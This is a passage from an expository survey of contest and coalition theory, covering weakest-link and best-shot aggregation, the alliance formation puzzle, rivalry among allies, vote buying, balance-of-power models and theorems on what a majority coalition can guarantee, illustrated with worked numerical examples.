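Most of the models so far add up the members' efforts. That suits pooled troops, because a soldier from one ally can stand in for a soldier from another. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, calls the other two common rules weakest link, where only the smallest effort counts, and best shot, where only the largest does. The weakest-link rule applies to countries guarding a shared frontier if an invader can cross wherever the guard is thinnest. The best-shot rule applies to laboratories looking for a remedy for the same disease, because one success is enough for everyone.

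### One formula for several rules

Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011), in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, use a formula that runs from the sum to the weakest link. Economists call it the CES formula, for "constant elasticity of substitution". If n members put in efforts x₁ to xₙ, the strength of their side is

S = n × ((x₁^γ + … + xₙ^γ) / n)^(1/γ).

The parameter γ describes how well one member's effort can replace another's. At γ = 1, efforts are perfect substitutes, and the group's strength S is their sum. As γ falls, the smaller efforts matter more, and as γ goes to minus infinity, S approaches n times the smallest effort. Three members who put in 1, 4 and 4 units have a strength of 9 at γ = 1, 6 at γ = −1 and 3 in the limit. If each put in 3 units, their strength would be 9 in every case. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel stop at γ = 1, but raising γ further gives more weight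 to the largest effort, and in the limit only that effort counts.

The factor n is appropriate when the members divide a frontier of fixed length among themselves. With nine members, each guards a ninth of it, so a unit of effort counts nine times as much. If each member instead brings its own border, the factor drops out and the side is only as strong as its smallest effort.

### Weakest link: which level to match

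On a weakest-link side, the least active member's effort determines the side's strength, so nobody gains by doing more than that member, and doing less weakens the whole side. The members therefore match each other's effort, and Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, finds no free-riding in equilibrium. However, they could match each other at many different levels of effort.

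Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, work out the range of levels when each defender has its own border and costs are linear. In their equilibria only one attacker is active, so the formulas also fit a single opponent. If victory is worth V to the attacker and v to each defender, the defenders can settle on any common effort x up to

Vv² / (V + v)²,

and the attacker replies with √(Vx) − x. When both values are 100, the upper limit is 25. If the nine settle there, the attacker also spends 25, the defenders win half the time, and each of them nets 25. If they settle on 1 unit each, the attacker needs only 9 to beat them 90% of the time, and each nets 9. All nine would prefer the higher level, but a member who moves from 1 to 25 alone just loses 24 units.

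Only the highest of these equilibria is "coalition-proof", meaning that no group of members could do better by changing their efforts together. Members who can talk and who trust each other should therefore reach it. Each member then contributes 25 units, as a commander would choose, so the usable share at this level is 1. The nine still use 225 units to match an opponent's 25, because they have to be strong everywhere, and unity would not reduce that total. If they only have to divide one frontier of fixed length, the highest level is 9 units each, and they win 90% of the time, as they would under a commander.

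If the weakest member decides and members value victory differently, the least motivated one limits the side's effort. Under the sum, the keenest member determines the side's total effort. Suppose that one of the nine values victory at 25 instead of 100. Even in the best equilibrium, that member puts in only 4 units, so the others do too, and their chance of winning drops from 50% to 20%. Lee finds that keener members have reason to subsidise less keen ones. Here, the other eight could restore everyone's effort to 25 by paying three-quarters of the ninth member's costs. Each would pay about 2.3 units, but their net payoff after the subsidy would rise from 16 to about 22.7.

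Members find it harder to settle on a high level of effort when they do not know each other's costs. Barbieri, Kovenock and colleagues (2019), in *Group contests with private information and the "Weakest Link"*, find that if two groups differ only in size, members of the smaller one put in more effort. A plausible reason is that a larger group is more likely to contain somebody for whom effort is very costly, and nobody wants to put in more than that person. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) proposes that members address the lack of trust by committing beforehand to rules that tie their own investment to the others'. The most notable rule is to match the smallest investment, which protects each member from being the only one to invest heavily. Something has to enforce the rule, though, and a computer program can do that more easily when members contribute money than when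 they contribute troops.

### Best shot: who steps forward

Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort in a group counts. *Top guns may not fire* (Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta, 2013) shows that when players can settle on fixed efforts, at most one member of each group is active in equilibrium. With a public prize worth 100 to everyone, the nine do as well as under the sum rule, but one member has to supply all 25 units. A commander would have that member supply 81 units.

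The member who spends need not be the one who values victory most. Suppose victory is worth 100 to one of the nine and 50 to each of the others. In one equilibrium, one of the others spends about 11 units against the opponent's 22, and the side wins only a third of the time. The member who values victory at 100 nets 33 on average by spending nothing, and could net at most 28 by spending. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the hope of free-riding in this way could explain why strong states join alliances such as NATO, since the strongest member gains nothing from the alliance if it makes all the effort itself.

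In these equilibria, everybody knows who will act. *The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information* (Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan, 2013) studies equilibria in which several members might act, in a contest where the higher effort always wins. Suppose nine identical members face one opponent, and the prize is worth 100 to each person. In this kind of equilibrium, each member stays idle 89% of the time and otherwise picks an effort at random. Nobody acts 35% of the time, exactly one member acts 39% of the time, and two or more act 26% of the time, though only the largest effort counts. The nine win 38% of the time, but would win 50% if they named one member to fight. Barbieri and colleagues find that a larger group is less likely to win in this kind of equilibrium.

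*Entry and disclosure in group contests* shows that a side puts in more effort when members learn how much their own teammates value victory, because they can tell who should act. A shared signal can also help them coordinate. In *Correlated play in weakest-link and best-shot group contests* (2024), teammates condition their efforts on something they all observe, such as a coin toss. Under the best-shot rule, the equilibrium is then unique except for which member is active. Barbieri and Topolyan (2025), in *A tractable group all-pay auction*, extend the idea to a wide range of complementarity between efforts. They find that the distribution of efforts does not depend on the details of the signal, and that teammates could reach it just by talking beforehand.

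Talk of this kind can prevent members from duplicating effort or all failing to contribute, but it does not make a member count the benefits to the other eight, so the chosen champion still spends 25 units instead of 81. The results below are for a public prize worth 100 to everyone, with linear costs and a decisiveness of 1.

| Aggregation rule | Chance that the nine win, deciding separately | Chance under one command |
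|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50% | 90% |
| Weakest link, one frontier divided among them | Anything up to 90% | 90% |
| Weakest link, a border for each member | Anything up to 50% | 50% |
| Best shot, one known champion | 50% | 90% |

Free-riding should therefore be mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under the best-shot rule. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this ordering in the laboratory.

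### When another member helps

Kolmar and Rommeswinkel show that if everyone on a side values victory equally, total effort stays the same as γ falls from the sum towards the weakest link. Free-riding therefore does not fade gradually as efforts become more complementary. In the example of the nine, total effort is always 25 units. This agrees with Lee's result because, at the exact weakest link, the members can still sustain a total of 25 units, but also higher and lower totals.

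Complementarity matters when members value victory differently. Suppose a group has two members, who value victory at 100 and 25, and faces an opponent who values it at 100. Adding a third member raises the group's chance of winning only if that member values victory enough, and the threshold depends on γ, the parameter for complementarity.

| γ | Group's chance of winning with two members | How much a third member must value victory to raise it |
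|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 50% | More than 100 |
| 0.5 | 38% | More than 62.5 |
| Close to 0 | 33% | More than 50 |
| Towards minus infinity (weakest link) | 29% | More than 40 |

As efforts become more complementary, it gets easier for a newcomer to help, but mainly because the half-hearted member already does more damage. A newcomer below the threshold has no effect under the sum and makes things worse in the other rows. A coalition that needs something from everyone should therefore be choosier about members than one that only pools troops, but it can't always choose. If a whole region is threatened, its defence has to include the country on the frontier, even if that country is unmotivated.

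Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's formula deliberately gives a side no advantage for size alone. They point out that in reality, 100,000 people demonstrating for one hour may make a different impression from 10,000 demonstrating for ten. If the same total effort counts for more when spread over more people, and doubling every member's effort doubles the side's strength, then adding equally keen members never hurts and can help. The rising costs in Esteban and Ray's model amount to a special case of this size advantage, combined with diminishing returns to effort.

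Birds provide some evidence that a group can gain from its size even when each member makes less effort. In a larger flock of ostriches, each bird spends less time with its head up, but at least one head is up more of the time. One alert bird can warn the rest, and hawks succeed less often against larger flocks of wood-pigeons. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel caution that birds may flock for other reasons and be safer only as a by-product. They also cite a comparison that found the same species in smaller flocks on islands with few or no predators than on the mainland, as one would expect if birds flock partly because of predators.

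### When the attacker needs only one success

In many conflicts the two sides face different rules. Chowdhury and Topolyan give the example of firms that run a secret cartel in several countries. If any one competition authority finds the evidence, the whole cartel is exposed, so the authorities face the best-shot rule and the firms face the weakest-link rule. A terrorist network hiding from several intelligence agencies is in the same position. When the network attacks, the roles reverse, because it needs only one successful plot and the agencies have to stop every plot. Which side has to be strong everywhere therefore depends on the task, and it can be the small, cohesive side if that side has to stay hidden from everyone.

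Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model a contest on several fronts between one attacker, who needs to win only one front, and one defender, who must hold them all. They find that the defender sometimes gives up without a fight, and that with many fronts the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if defence has an advantage on each front. Division within the defending side cannot explain these results, because the defender is a single player.

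The risks on separate fronts add up. Suppose a defender puts nine times the attacker's effort into each of nine fronts, and the outcomes are independent. The defender holds any given front with probability 90%, but all nine with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

With more fronts, even excellent defences are not enough. Imagine 195 defenders, roughly one for each country in the world, each of whom holds with probability 0.99. If their fates are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

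0.99¹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.14.

For all the defenders to hold with a probability of 90%, each would need to hold with a probability of about 99.95%. The overall probability falls sharply as each defender becomes less reliable. It is 82% if each holds with a probability of 99.9%, and about 1 in 22,000 if each holds with a probability of 95%.

The 14% figure depends most on the assumption that the defenders fail independently. If all 195 instead share a single defence that fails for everyone at once 1% of the time, each still has a 99% chance of holding, but the chance that all hold rises to 99% too. If half of each defender's risk comes from a common flaw and the rest from separate bad luck, all hold 37% of the time.

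Another kind of sharing lowers the risk itself. If the defenders keep a common reserve that repairs nine out of ten breaches before they become fatal, each defender's risk falls from 1% to 0.1% and the chance that all hold rises to 82%. Shared warnings help if the attacker has to try targets one at a time. If the remaining defenders close the gap after ten attempts, the attacker gets only ten chances at 1% each, and the defenders survive about 90% of the time.

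The calculation also assumes that losing one defender means losing everything. This might hold if the attacker needs only one foothold from which nobody can dislodge it, but most coalitions can survive some losses. If the 195 can lose up to three members and still win, their chance of winning is 87%, and if they can lose up to five, it is 99%. Independence then looks much better, because many members are very unlikely to fall together. If one surviving defender is enough for the coalition to recover, the best-shot rule applies again. The risk of total defeat would then be 1% with a single shared defence and practically zero with 195 independent ones.

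## Allies who must also guard against each other

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, ask how the prospect of a quarrel over the spoils affects allies while they are still fighting the enemy. They cite Britain and France, which cooperated on economic policy for most of the First World War but became the main rivals for German compensation as victory grew certain. They also cite American officers preparing for talks with the British in January 1941, who warned that postwar interests were "never absent from British minds" and that the United States should look after its own.

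### Three equal rivals

Suppose A, B and C compete for a prize of 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and m = 1. If all three fight alone and their efforts add up to T, an extra unit from A raises A's chance of winning by (T − a) / T², where a is A's own effort. A keeps adding effort until

100(T − a) / T² = 1.

The players are equal, so T = 3a, which gives a = 200/9, or about 22.2. Each wins a third of the time and nets 33.3 − 22.2 = 11.1, a ninth of the prize.

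If A and B ally against C and agree to split the prize equally, victory is worth 50 to each ally and 100 to C. The two sides' efforts are in the same ratio as these values, so the allies spend 11.1 between them and C spends 22.2. The alliance wins only a third of the time, and each ally nets 16.7 − 5.6 = 11.1, the same as before.

If A and B cannot commit to sharing, they will fight each other for the prize after beating C. Each will spend 25 on that fight and win it half the time, so beating C is worth only 25 to each of them. As Ke and colleagues show, A and B therefore spend a total of 4 units against C's 16 and beat C 20% of the time. A and B each net 3 on average.

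| Arrangement | Effort of A and B together against C | C's effort | Chance that C loses | Net gain of A and of B | Net gain of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67% | 11.1 each | 11.1 |
| Alliance, equal split | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33% | 11.1 each | 44.4 |
| Alliance, fight over the spoils | 4 | 16 | 20% | 3 each | 64 |
| Alliance under one command, equal split | 25 | 25 | 50% | 12.5 each | 25 |

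States often form alliances, yet in this model A and B gain nothing from one and may lose most of what they had, while C benefits most. Economists call this the alliance formation puzzle. *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* (2011), a survey, separates two causes: the familiar free-rider problem, and a "hold-up problem", in which allies hold back now because a later fight between them will use up their gains. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics reached a similar result in *Olson vs. Coase* (2003). In their model, three players choose their efforts at the start, knowing that victorious allies will fight each other, and no two of them want to ally.

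Even under a single command, each ally's net gain would rise only from 11.1 to 12.5, because the prize is private. If A and B are instead defending their independence, which each values at 100, they beat C half the time despite free-riding. If they also expect a later quarrel that will cost each of them 25, victory is worth 75 to each. Their chance of winning then falls from 50% to 43%, a much smaller drop than the one from 33% to 20% in the table.

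### Ways out of the puzzle

An alliance can benefit its members if pooling their strength makes them more than proportionally stronger. In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) studies three players whose strength is fixed in advance, so they cannot free-ride. He finds that two of them will ally against the third if and only if the contest success function has increasing returns.

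With the ratio form, this means m must be above 1. Suppose each player has a strength of 1, and A and B fight each other for the prize if they beat C. The alliance beats C with probability 2^m / (2^m + 1), and each ally then has an even chance in the second fight. At m = 1, each ally wins the prize a third of the time, the same as it would alone. At m = 2, this rises to 40%, and at m = 0.5 it falls to 29%.

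Skaperdas also finds that weaker players tend to unite against the strongest. A strong ally helps more against the third player but is harder to beat afterwards. If the strengths are 3, 2 and 2 and m = 2, a weak player ends up with the prize 24% of the time if it fights alone, 27% if it allies with the strong player and 32% if it allies with the other weak one.

Konrad and Kovenock (2008), in *The Alliance Formation Puzzle and Capacity Constraints*, show that spending limits of an intermediate size can also make an alliance worthwhile, by overcoming both free-riding and the prospect of internal conflict. An all-pay auction, in which the higher effort always wins, gives a rough idea of how. Suppose nobody can spend more than 10 in any one contest. If the three players fight alone, they each spend 10 and net 23.3. But if A and B commit just over 5 each before C moves, C cannot outspend them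 and gives up. Neither ally contributes less, because C would then win. Even if A and B then spend 10 each fighting one another, each nets about 35. If the limit were above 33, each ally would spend more than half the prize across the two fights, and the alliance would no longer be worthwhile.

Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, finds that free-riding has the benefit of making the whole conflict less severe. In her model, this effect can be enough to sustain stable alliances, although the winners still fight over what they produce together. For example, if four players compete for a prize of 100 and all fight alone at m = 1, each spends 18.75 and nets 6.25. If they form two rival pairs, and the winning pair then fights over the prize, each player nets 9.4. However, a player who deserted its partner while the other pair stayed together would net 25,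 so less fighting does not always make alliances stable. This benefit also requires free-riders on both sides, and a unified opponent has none.

A fourth remedy, the same one that can help larger groups, is to tie each ally's share to its contribution. If A and B divide the prize entirely in proportion to effort, A's chance of winning times its share is

(a + b) / (a + b + c) × a / (a + b) = a / (a + b + c).

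This is also A's chance of winning if it fought alone. Each ally therefore spends 22.2 units, as if there were no alliance, and nets 11.1. The allies no longer free-ride, but competing for shares makes them overspend. If they divide half the prize equally and half in proportion to effort, the free-riding and overspending cancel out. They spend 25 units between them, win half the time and net 12.5 each, as they would under one command. This only works if the alliance can measure contributions and enforce the division after the war.

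### Arms against the enemy, arms against the partner

Allies who can't rely on such a division may prepare to take their share by force. Economists call the choice between arms and production "guns versus butter". An ally with an untrustworthy partner also has to arm against that partner, as in Münster's model. In the example of A, B and C, a cost of 1 per unit means that each unit of arms reduces production by one unit.

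If arms against the enemy are useless against the partner, the allies do poorly whether they arm against each other before or after the war. If they arm after beating C, their chance of victory is the 20% shown in the table. If they must arm in advance, they have already built these arms by the time the spoils are at stake, so beating C is again worth 50 to each of them. Together they spend 11.1 units against C and win a third of the time. But each also spends 8.3 units on arms against the other, which are wasted if C wins, and nets only 2.8.

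Now suppose the allies use the same arms against C and against each other, and all of these arms survive the war with C. Each ally's strength in the second fight then equals its contribution to the first, so the allies win the prize in proportion to their contributions. The calculation is the same as for proportional shares.

| Arms for the fight between A and B | Total effort against C | Chance that C loses | Net gain of A and of B |
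|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, bought after beating C | 4 | 20% | 3 each |
| Separate, bought in advance | 11.1 | 33% | 2.8 each |
| The same arms that beat C | 44.4 | 67% | 11.1 each |

All three rows assume that the allies will certainly fight each other if they win. Changing only how the arms are used multiplies the allies' effort against C by eleven and more than triples the chance that C loses.

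Most real weapons probably fall somewhere in between. An army can be used against a former ally more easily than a fortress built facing the enemy. The war may also use up what an ally sends to it. If half of the soldiers at the front die, a soldier kept at home counts twice as much in a later fight with the partner as one sent to the front, so a suspicious ally has reason to arm heavily and send little. Ke and colleagues cite a claim that the Soviets suspected something like this in the Second World War, when they saw the delay in opening a second front as a way for the Western Allies to shift casualties onto them.

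Sometimes allies already have resources with no other use, such as soldiers a country has called up. In *Collective Action and Intra-group Conflict with Fixed Budgets*, Konrad and Morath (2024) give each group member a budget of this kind, whose size the others do not know. A member can use the budget to help the group win a prize or to fight other members for that prize. The group often succeeds despite this internal conflict. In some equilibria all members contribute, while in others volunteers make the whole contribution.

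### When rivalry makes allies commit more

In Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, rivalry between two allies makes them arm more and free-ride less, and their common enemy becomes more likely to lose. As in the paradox of power, all three players choose between arms and production. If the alliance holds and wins, each ally keeps its own output and gets a share of the enemy's in proportion to its own arms. With probability r, the alliance collapses and all three fight over everyone's output.

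Let w be the enemy's share of all resources. Dividing Niou and Zeigler's formula for the allies' arms by the total arms of all three players gives the chance that the enemy loses:

(1 + K) / 3, where K = w + r(1 − w).

K rises with r, so a greater risk of collapse always makes the enemy more likely to lose. If each player starts with 100 units, the model gives the following results.

| Chance of collapse | Arms of each ally | Enemy's arms | Chance that the enemy loses | Chance that the allies win together | Net result for each ally |
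|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6 | 74.1 | 44% | 44% | 37.0 |
| 25% | 37.5 | 75.0 | 50% | 38% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 46.3 | 74.1 | 56% | 28% | 37.0 |
| 100% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67% | 0 | 33.3 |

Niou and Zeigler call the rise in the fourth column the "alliance paradox". Part of the rise comes from counting any victory by either ally, including one in which that ally has also defeated its partner. The chance that the two stay together and win falls from 44% to 28% as the risk of collapse rises from zero to a half. Some rivalry helps if the aim is only for the enemy to lose, but it hurts if both allies have to survive.

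The allies gain very little from their rivalry. Niou and Zeigler prove that some degree of rivalry always raises an ally's payoff, and they describe the rise as considerable when the players are equal. But by their formula, that rise is at most about 1%, from 37.0 to 37.5. The enemy's payoff falls much more, from 92.6 without rivalry to 75 when the chance of collapse is 25%.

This result differs from the alliance formation puzzle because it assumes that the allies use the same arms against the enemy and each other, and must have them ready in case the alliance collapses. An ally who free-rides on the common defence therefore also leaves itself exposed to its partner. In the puzzle, the allies don't fight each other until after victory, and they buy new arms for that fight, so expecting it only makes victory less attractive.

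Niou and Zeigler defend the timing in their model by pointing out that allies can turn on each other before victory. One of their examples shows how the same arms can be used against a common enemy and against an ally. Saudi Arabia and smaller Gulf states financed Iraq's war against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, one of those states. The Gulf states had also hedged by forming an alliance among themselves and moving closer to the United States.

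The model leaves out the danger that an ally will switch sides, because a deserter cannot join the enemy. Rivalry harms the enemy so much that it would have good reason to offer one of the allies a better deal. Niou and Zeigler recognise this incentive, but they argue that switching sides is often politically impossible. Israel, for example, could not have formed an alliance with Egypt or Syria against the other in the 1960s. If allies can switch sides, mutual suspicion may weaken the coalition, because each ally has reason to leave before the other does.

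In experiments by Ke and colleagues, subjects fought the outsider about equally hard whether or not they would have to fight their allies afterwards. This gives some reason to doubt that a later fight discourages allies as much as the puzzle predicts.

### When one ally is stronger

The risk of rivalry can lead a weaker ally to arm much more, even as the stronger ally arms slightly less. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, the allies have 46 and 29 units of resources and the enemy has 25. If the alliance is certain to hold, the stronger ally puts 16.9 units into arms and the weaker only 0.4, an extreme case of the free-riding that Olson predicted for small members. If the alliance has an even chance of collapsing, the stronger ally puts in 16.4 units and the weaker 13. The weaker ally then spends almost 45% of its resources on arms, compared with about 36% for the stronger.

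The enemy's chance of losing rises from 42% to 54%, but the weaker ally's payoff falls from 11.9 to 9.9, while the stronger ally's rises from 12.4 to 15. A threatened small country may therefore look like an ideal ally, even though it would be better off if it could trust its partner.

A small player that can choose its partner should therefore be wary of a large one. Niou and Zeigler consider a player with 30 units who can ally with a player who also has 30 or with one who has 40. It prefers the equal partner even if that alliance has a 50% chance of collapsing and the other only 25%. It prefers the larger partner when the risks are 95% and 5% respectively. They conclude that a weak player does better to join a stronger one if the two are friends, but should otherwise balance against it, even with the help of an enemy.

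### Giving resources to an ally

When allies face the same adversary on separate fronts, a transfer of money or troops from one ally to another can benefit the giver as well as the recipient, as in General Lotto games. Kovenock and Roberson's *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with Application to the Economics of Alliances* studies transfers that each ally agrees to purely out of self-interest.

Díaz-García, Bullo and Marden (2024), in *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games*, give an example with m = 1 on each front. One ally has 6 units and a front worth 2, while the other has 1 unit and a front worth 10. The adversary has 6 units to divide between the fronts, and sends 0.8 units against the first ally. If that ally gives one unit to the other, the adversary sends 0.38 units against it instead. The giver's chance of winning its front rises from 88% to 93%, and the recipient's from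 16% to 26%.

A self-interested ally still gives too little. In this example, it does best by giving about 1.1 units, whereas a commander who valued both fronts would transfer 4.8. Without a transfer, the allies can expect to win 3.4 of the 12 points at stake. The voluntary transfer raises this to 4.6 and the commander's transfer raises it to 6.5, so the voluntary transfer achieves only about 40% of the commander's gain.

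Many pairs of allies will not give each other anything. Suppose the giver has a budget B₁ and a front worth v₁, and the recipient has B₃ and a front worth v₃. A transfer can benefit both only if

B₁ − B₃ > 2√(B₁B₃v₁ / v₃),

and if the adversary finds both fronts worth contesting. Equal allies can't meet this condition, since the left side is zero. The giver has to be much richer than the recipient, especially if its own front is valuable. Díaz-García and colleagues also show that gifts can benefit both sides in larger networks of conflicts, even between two players who are fighting each other, as long as other conflicts link them indirectly. This could help rivals who share an enemy, but their model does not let the recipient decide to attack the giver on a new front.

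*Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) studies transfers in which the recipient gets only part of what the giver sends. The loss represents the inefficiencies of forming an alliance. In the example with budgets of 6, 6 and 1, even a small transfer helps the giver only if at least 31% of it arrives.

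## Who joins a coalition, and what a majority can guarantee

Most of the models so far take the two sides as given and predict how hard their members will fight. Others predict who will join with whom, given each player's strength. The best-known prediction is the size principle of the political scientist William Riker, who argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that people form coalitions only as large as they believe they need to win.

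### The smallest coalition that can win

Suppose three parties hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the seats in a parliament, and any majority can divide a prize of 100 as it likes. Any two parties have a majority, so adding the third only means sharing the prize with one more party. If coalition members share the prize in proportion to their seats, they get the following amounts.

| Coalition | Party with 40% | Party with 35% | Party with 25% |
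|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| 40% and 35% | 53 | 47 | 0 |
| 40% and 25% | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| 35% and 25% | 0 | 58 | 42 |

The two smaller parties both do best with each other, and their coalition has the fewest seats of any that can win. But all three pairs are minimum winning coalitions, which would no longer win if either member left. If the parties can bargain over shares, the largest can offer the smallest 45 instead of 42, and the middle party can then make one of them a better offer. No agreement is stable, because some pair can always do better by leaving out the third party.

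Expectations about the future can stop this cycle. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu 2026) gives an example in which three people decide each month which two of them will share a room. Bella's monthly payoff is 2 if she shares with Ann, 3 if she shares with Carol and 1 if she lives alone. Suppose everyone expects that if Bella leaves Ann for Carol, Carol will move in with Ann a month later and Bella will end up alone. This threat is credible because Carol prefers Ann to Bella. Bella then stays with Ann as long as the months after the first carry at least half the weight in her total payoff.

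Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* lists the conditions for Riker's claim. The players are rational and fully informed, they can pay each other, and the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. If a third party would add more to the prize than it takes, the other two should let it in. Players who aren't sure their partners will turn up may also want extra members. Suppose a proposal needs three votes in a council of five, and each supporter has an 80% chance of turning up. A coalition of three wins 51% of the time, a coalition of four 82% and a coalition of five 94%. If the members divide a prize of 100 equally, each can expect 17.1 in a coalition of three, 20.5 in a coalition of four and 18.8 in a coalition of five. If supporters turn up 90% of the time, a coalition of three gives each member the largest expected share.

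Game theorists had doubts about Riker's work from the start. Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, advised one publisher to reject his book, while Martin Shubik recommended it to another but thought that Riker relied too heavily on zero-sum games (Damiani 2026, *Looking for "a Genuine Science of Politics"*). Shepsle (1974, *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*) defended the size principle with an analysis of five-player games. But Hardin (1976, *Hollow Victory*) showed that it holds only for a very restricted class of games, and found that votes in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violated it.

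### Buying a majority that lasts

A bare majority is also easy to break. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two rivals who buy votes in turn. The second buyer sees what the first has paid and can then try to bribe members of the first buyer's coalition.

Suppose there are nine voters who don't care about the issue, and the second buyer would pay up to 20 to win. If the first buyer buys five votes, the second needs to win over just one of those voters, so the first must pay all five 20 each. If the first buys six, the second needs to win over two and can offer them at most 10 each.

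| Votes the first buyer pays for | Votes the second must win back | Payment per voter | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| 7 | 3 | 6.7 | 47 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 36 |

Buying all nine voters costs about a third as much as buying a bare majority, but the cheapest coalition size changes if some voters are harder to persuade. If four of the nine each demand an extra 10 because they dislike the proposal, buying seven votes is cheapest. Buying a bare majority is cheapest only if those four each demand more than 40 extra.

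In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) worked out exactly when a bare majority or a coalition of everyone will form, and found an error in one of the earlier results. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the correction in their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, but still expected bare majorities to be rare. By the same reasoning, a military coalition whose enemy can bribe its members should recruit more of them than it strictly needs.

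### States that others need

Players with armies must also consider what their partners will do after winning. Suppose three states have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, and any side with more than half of the remaining strength can eliminate the others without losses. The two smaller states could eliminate the largest, but the state with 35 could then eliminate the one with 25. The weaker member of any other pair would face the same danger. If nobody can make binding promises, the weaker state in each pair should refuse the alliance, and all three survive.

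In 1986, Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published a model of the balance of power in which states can also survive by giving up resources. As Bloch explains, a coalition with more than half of all resources can seize the rest. Leaders want more resources, but not if getting them endangers their own state's existence. They won't help an ally gain more than half of the total, because that ally could then eliminate them.

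Niou and Ordeshook call a country "essential" if it belongs to at least one minimum winning coalition. They prove that a system can defeat every threat to eliminate a member if and only if all its members are essential. If three countries have resources of 40, 35 and 25, all three are essential. Suppose the two larger ones threaten the smallest. The largest can hope to gain at most 10 units from the war, which would bring it to exactly half of the total, and the smallest can offer it those 10 units immediately. After the transfer, the countries have 50, 35 and 15. The largest has no reason to join another war, and the other two can't win one without it.

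A country's safety depends less on its size than on whether others need it. If four countries have 40, 32, 24 and 4 units, the smallest is not essential, because any coalition that wins with it would also win without it. If they have 48, 24, 24 and 4, the smallest is essential because it can give the largest a majority. It can also give the largest the 2 units it needs to reach half, and still have 2 left. In 1991, Niou and Ordeshook modelled the threats and counter-threats as open-ended bargaining and again found that a country survives if and only if it is essential.

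### Why contest models favour a coalition of everyone

In these models a coalition spends nothing to win, so the winners can gain only by leaving somebody out. In a contest, rivals spend resources on fighting, and a coalition of everyone avoids that spending. The three equal rivals A, B and C each net 11.1 from a prize of 100 if they all fight alone, but 33.3 if they share it peacefully.

Whether this peace lasts depends on what a player who leaves expects the others to do. If the other two would fight each other, a player has no reason to leave. But if they would stay together, the player who leaves would net 44.4, as C does when A and B ally and split the prize equally. Leaving is more tempting in a larger group. In a group of nine, each player gets 11.1 by staying, but would net 79 by fighting the other eight if they stayed together.

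If a public prize is worth 100 to each player, a player who deserts the coalition would net only 25 instead of a certain 100. Bloch finds that a coalition of everyone is always an equilibrium if players expect it to collapse when one of them leaves. If they expect the others to stay together, it is an equilibrium only if each member's benefit does not fall too fast as the coalition grows. He also notes that economists using such models still have to explain why universal peace does not always prevail.

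### When the opponent threatens everyone

An opponent who threatens everyone's survival gives a coalition a reason to recruit members that Riker's theory predicts it would leave out. Suppose each member has a strength of 1, the opponent has a strength of 4, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. Five members win 56% of the time and nine win 69%. If they are fighting over a prize of 100 that they must divide equally, each member's expected share falls from 11.1 to 7.7 as the coalition grows from five to nine. If they are fighting for survival, which each values at 100, each member's expected value rises from 56 to 69.

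How much a newcomer gains by joining depends on whether victory would also save outsiders. If eight members are already fighting, a ninth raises the chance of victory from 66.7% to 69.2%. If victory would save outsiders too, joining is worth 2.6 to the ninth on a scale where survival is worth 100, and it should join only if the burden of doing so is smaller. If the coalition can protect only its own members and outsiders are certain to die, joining is worth 69.

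The opponent can also try to divide the coalition by treating its members differently. Ali and Liu find that in repeated games, a coalition can withstand punishment only if its members' interests are highly aligned. Otherwise, punishments aimed at particular members can split it. A credible threat to kill everyone aligns the members' interests, but an offer to spare some of them makes their interests diverge. Members could compensate one another, but Ali and Liu show that this fully aligns their interests only if the payments are secret, because otherwise the punishments can depend on who paid whom.

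### What a large majority can guarantee

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, asked how much a coalition can be sure of getting when it doesn't know all the relevant facts. She studied symmetric unit-sum games. In these games, each of n players chooses an action, and the rules divide one unit of shares among them based on those actions and possibly an unknown fact. The game is symmetric if two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

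Taylor's first theorem states that in some games of this kind, any majority can get almost everything. Suppose that players choose a number from 1 to k, and those who choose the most popular number divide the shares equally. A majority can secretly draw a number at random and have all its members choose it, which guarantees that it will be the most popular. An outsider guesses it with a probability of 1/k and then gets at most 2/n of the shares, because more than half of the players have chosen it. There are fewer than n/2 outsiders, so on average their combined share is at most

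n/2 × 1/k × 2/n = 1/k.

If k = 100, the majority gets at least 99%, so no strategy can guarantee a minority more than a negligible share in every such game.

The second theorem applies to all symmetric unit-sum games. If a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows the other side's strategy, it can get an average of at least (k − 1)/k of the shares. To do this, it forms k − 1 groups, each the same size as the other side. Each group independently chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the other side, and any members left over can do what they like.

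Because the game is symmetric, each of these groups gets the same average share, s, as the other side. There are k such groups if we include the other side, and together they can't get more than the whole. Therefore

ks ≤ 1, so s ≤ 1/k,

and the coalition gets at least the remaining (k − 1)/k.

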